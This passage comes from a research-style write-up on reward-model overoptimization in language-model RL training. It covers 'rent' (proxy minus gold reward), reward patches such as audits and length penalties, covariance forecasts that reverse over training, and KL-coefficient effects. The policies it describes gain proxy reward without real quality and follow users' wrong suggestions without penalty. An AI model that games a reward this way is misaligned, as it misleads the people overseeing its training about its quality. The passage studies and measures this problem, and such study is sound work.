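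Their measurements with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), though plain $\log M$ did nearly as well (0.990). But they only selected from or reweighted 8,192 fixed responses per prompt, without training any policies, and this can't produce a divergence of more than about 9 nats. In the rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues, the policies ended reinforcement learning 112 to 261 nats from where they started.

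### Rent during training

That study, from October 2026, tracked rent ($\rho$), the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and gold reward stopped improving around step 370.

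Gold reward mostly levelled off in these runs instead of falling as it had in 2022. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. The evidence is weak, since the comparison of KL coefficients used only one run for most settings. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it had a similar effect to stopping early. Gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty.

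A behaviour can have high rent without becoming more common. In the rent-seeking study, responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other responses, but nearly the same proxy reward. Training hardly changed how often policies followed such suggestions, as the covariance formula predicts for a feature that is nearly uncorrelated with proxy reward.

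### Thirteen earlier patches

Wang and colleagues had also trained policies with 13 different changes to the reward, most of them meant to reduce rent. In the later forecasting study, Wang and colleagues used these patches to test a forecast of rent, which puts $\rho$ in place of a feature:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(\rho, \Delta r)\big]$$

Seven patches were random audits, which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for some or all responses, usually with a penalty for high rent. Four were length penalties of different strengths. One audited the responses on which two proxies disagreed, and another used the lower of two proxies' scores.

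The forecast ranked the patches almost perfectly by their effect on rent. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.91 at step 50, 0.97 at step 100 and 0.99 at step 150. The researchers already knew the outcomes, but the formula had no parameters to fit to them.

Much of this test was easy, though. An audit with probability $q$, fine $F$ and tolerance $\tau$ changes the expected reward by

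$$\Delta r = -q\,\big[\rho + F \max(0,\, \rho - \tau)\big]$$

A reward that penalizes rent directly always falls as rent rises, so their covariance must be negative, and the resulting reduction in rent is predictable without a forecast. The forecast also ordered the length penalties well, with correlations of 0.80 to 1.00. This result is more informative, although there were only four length penalties.

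Forecasts of gold reward were much worse, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.51. Among the audits alone, the correlations were slightly to moderately negative. A developer usually cares more about quality than rent, and the two can diverge. In the rent-seeking study, judges preferred the final policy to the starting one 67% of the time without a patch, 60% with a length penalty, 71% with random audits of 5% of responses, and 76% with gold reward throughout.

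### The ranking that reversed

The harder test used the six edited reward models from the main analysis of the factorial runs. Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before training and measured rent with the original proxy throughout. The table below gives changes in rent in standard deviations, and its last column gives the extra KL divergence from the policy at the switch, in nats per token. Both are measured relative to policies trained on the placebo.

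| Prices of headers, lists and summaries | Forecast for rent | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down, up | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.001 |
| Up, down, down | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 | 0.008 |
| Up, up, up | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 | 0.006 |
| Up, up, down | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 | 0.045 |
| Down, down, down | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 | 0.069 |
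| Down, up, down | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 | 0.091 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast's correlation with the observed ranking was 0.94 for rent and 0.89 for gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for rent had fallen to −0.77. The edit in the last row reduced rent the most early on and increased it the most by the end.

A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed rankings at steps 25 and 200 also had a correlation of −0.77. Almost all the late increase in rent came from lower gold reward. The original proxy's scores changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

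Six reward models are very few for a rank correlation. Random orderings would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.77 about one time in ten. The reversal recurred when the researchers gave all the reward models the same spread of scores (1.00 early, −0.60 late) and when they used GRPO (0.89 early, −0.83 late). Both repeats used the same six reward models, so they are good evidence that training noise didn't cause the reversal but weak evidence of how other edits would behave.

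Forecasts of formatting and length stayed accurate throughout, so the loss of quality must have come from something else. To check this, Wang and colleagues estimated how much rent was associated with each of the five measured features at the start. The observed changes in those features implied that rent would fall by 0.011 standard deviations on average, but it rose by 0.118. They did not identify what the policies were doing to cause this rise.

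When the researchers replaced the reward model with each of three ordinary alternatives, rent fell and gold reward rose under all three, as forecast, and the ranking of the three was the same at step 200 as at the start. With the best replacement, rent fell by 0.10 standard deviations early in training and 0.38 late. The matching order is weak evidence for the forecast, because three models would match a predicted order by chance one time in six, and it was easy to guess that a Qwen model trained on 80,000 preference pairs would beat one trained on 20,000.

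The replacements may also have kept their order because their predicted effects were larger. The forecasts for the best and worst of them were −0.065 and −0.033, while the edited models' forecasts were all within 0.009 of zero. An unexpected side effect would therefore have to be much larger to reverse the order of the replacements than to reverse the order of the edited models.

### Distance travelled after a price cut

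Wang and colleagues propose that the reversal depends on how far the policy moves. Across the six edited models, the rank correlation between extra distance and the late change in rent was 0.89, and it was 0.77 in both repeats. The policies moved furthest under the two edits that reduced the reward for headers. Under these edits, the drop in headers roughly matched the forecast early in training but ended up two to three times as large as forecast.

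The explanation is plausible because the covariance can change more when the policy moves farther. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and distance can't be the whole cause. A policy that switched to the replacement Llama reward model moved about as far as it did under the fourth edit in the table, yet its rent fell.

How far a policy moves is also hard to predict before training. In the first batch, policies moved further when the difference between the new and old scores varied more among responses to the same prompt. That relationship disappeared once all the reward models had the same spread of scores.

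### The effect of the KL coefficient

Another set of runs tested whether the policy ends up where the theory says it should. Suppose training changes the policy only by making one feature more or less common, so that $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_0\, e^{\theta f}$. A price change $p$ pushes $\theta$ in one direction and the KL penalty pulls it back:

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = \eta\,(p - \beta\,\theta), \qquad \theta(s) = \frac{p}{\beta}\big(1 - e^{-\eta \beta s}\big)$$

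Here $s$ is the number of training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first steps should therefore look the same for every $\beta$. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy should move further before it settles and take longer to settle, both in proportion to $1/\beta$.

Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps at each of three values of $\beta$. They fitted a curve of this shape to the change in formatting.

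| β | Final change (formatting elements) | Time constant (steps) | Initial slope (elements per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |

The initial slope hardly depended on $\beta$, as predicted, so a developer can't learn much from the first few updates about which KL coefficient to choose. Dividing $\beta$ by four should have quadrupled both the final change and the time constant, but they grew by factors of only 1.9 and 2.5.

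The curves fit well if the effective coefficient is $\beta + \beta_0$, with $\beta_0 = 0.0065$. The researchers conjecture that $\beta_0$ is an implicit regularizer, meaning that the optimizer itself pulls the policy toward its starting point, perhaps because its steps are finite or its updates are capped. Gao and colleagues had also noted that PPO limits the speed of each update, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point.

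Part of the shortfall could also arise because the $1/\beta$ rule for the final change is a first-order approximation, and the exact drift can grow more slowly than $1/\beta$ as $\beta$ falls. In the earlier bullet-point example, reducing $\beta$ fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, increased the exact drift only about 3.4 times. Wang and colleagues point out that formatting was still increasing as $\beta$ fell, so it hadn't reached a ceiling, but the growth in exact drift slows well before any ceiling.

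### A test of both explanations

The researchers then designed runs to test both ideas and fixed their criteria in advance. One new reward model raised the reward for headers and list markers, and another lowered it by the same amount. The two models' scores had equal spreads. The researchers trained from three starting policies for 400 steps at three values of $\beta$. They forecast the change in formatting by dividing the starting covariance between formatting and the change in reward by $\beta + 0.0065$.

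| β | Price change | Change in formatting ÷ forecast | Extra distance | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Rise | 0.60 | −0.042 | −0.13 |
| 0.00125 | Cut | 2.47 | 0.085 | −0.48 |
| 0.005 | Rise | 0.52 | 0.010 | −0.11 |
| 0.005 | Cut | 0.53 | 0.038 | −0.07 |
| 0.02 | Rise | 0.35 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | Cut | 1.27 | 0.008 | −0.01 |

Policies moved further after the cut than after the rise in all nine comparisons, even though the starting covariance was only half as large for the cut. But gold reward fell more after the cut only at the smallest $\beta$, where every response had reached the length limit. The correlation between extra distance and the change in gold reward was −0.35, weaker than the required −0.5. The test therefore supported the link between the cut and greater distance, but not the link between distance and lost quality.

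The implicit regularizer did only partly better. A new fit gave $\beta_0 = 0.0029$ after price rises, less than half the earlier estimate, and zero after price cuts, although a fixed property of the optimizer should have affected both.

Measuring the covariance again at step 400 gave the most direct evidence of why forecasts decay. At $\beta = 0.02$, the incentive to remove formatting after the price cut had grown to 2.1 times its starting value, which fits the larger-than-expected response. At $\beta = 0.005$, the incentive had changed sign for all three starting policies. The reward model had initially discouraged formatting relative to the placebo, but now encouraged it, on responses that had become 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo policy's. The researchers don't know why.

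### Reading drift off the closed-form optimum

Calculating the end of training directly from the formula for the KL optimum would have overstated the drift more than fourfold. To first order, the formula multiplies covariance by $1/\beta$ to get drift, and $1/\beta$ is 200 at $\beta = 0.005$. Adding $\beta_0 = 0.0065$ to $\beta$ reduces the multiplier to 87, but after the price rise, formatting reached only 52% of the drift forecast with that multiplier. The effective multiplier was therefore about 45, in line with the factorial runs.

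Using the exact formula doesn't solve the problem. At $\beta = 0.005$, a lead of 0.1 standard deviations in reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. If a developer reweights 16 samples per prompt this way, the highest-scoring sample usually gets almost all the weight, so the result is close to best-of-16. The policies in the rent-seeking study ended at least 112 nats from their starting point. Their typical responses were around $e^{112}$ times less probable under the starting policy, so no practical number of samples from that policy would include them.

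The starting covariance is still a useful guide to early drift. For longer runs, Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence and remeasuring the covariance at a checkpoint, especially after an edit that reduces the penalty for something the policy already does often.
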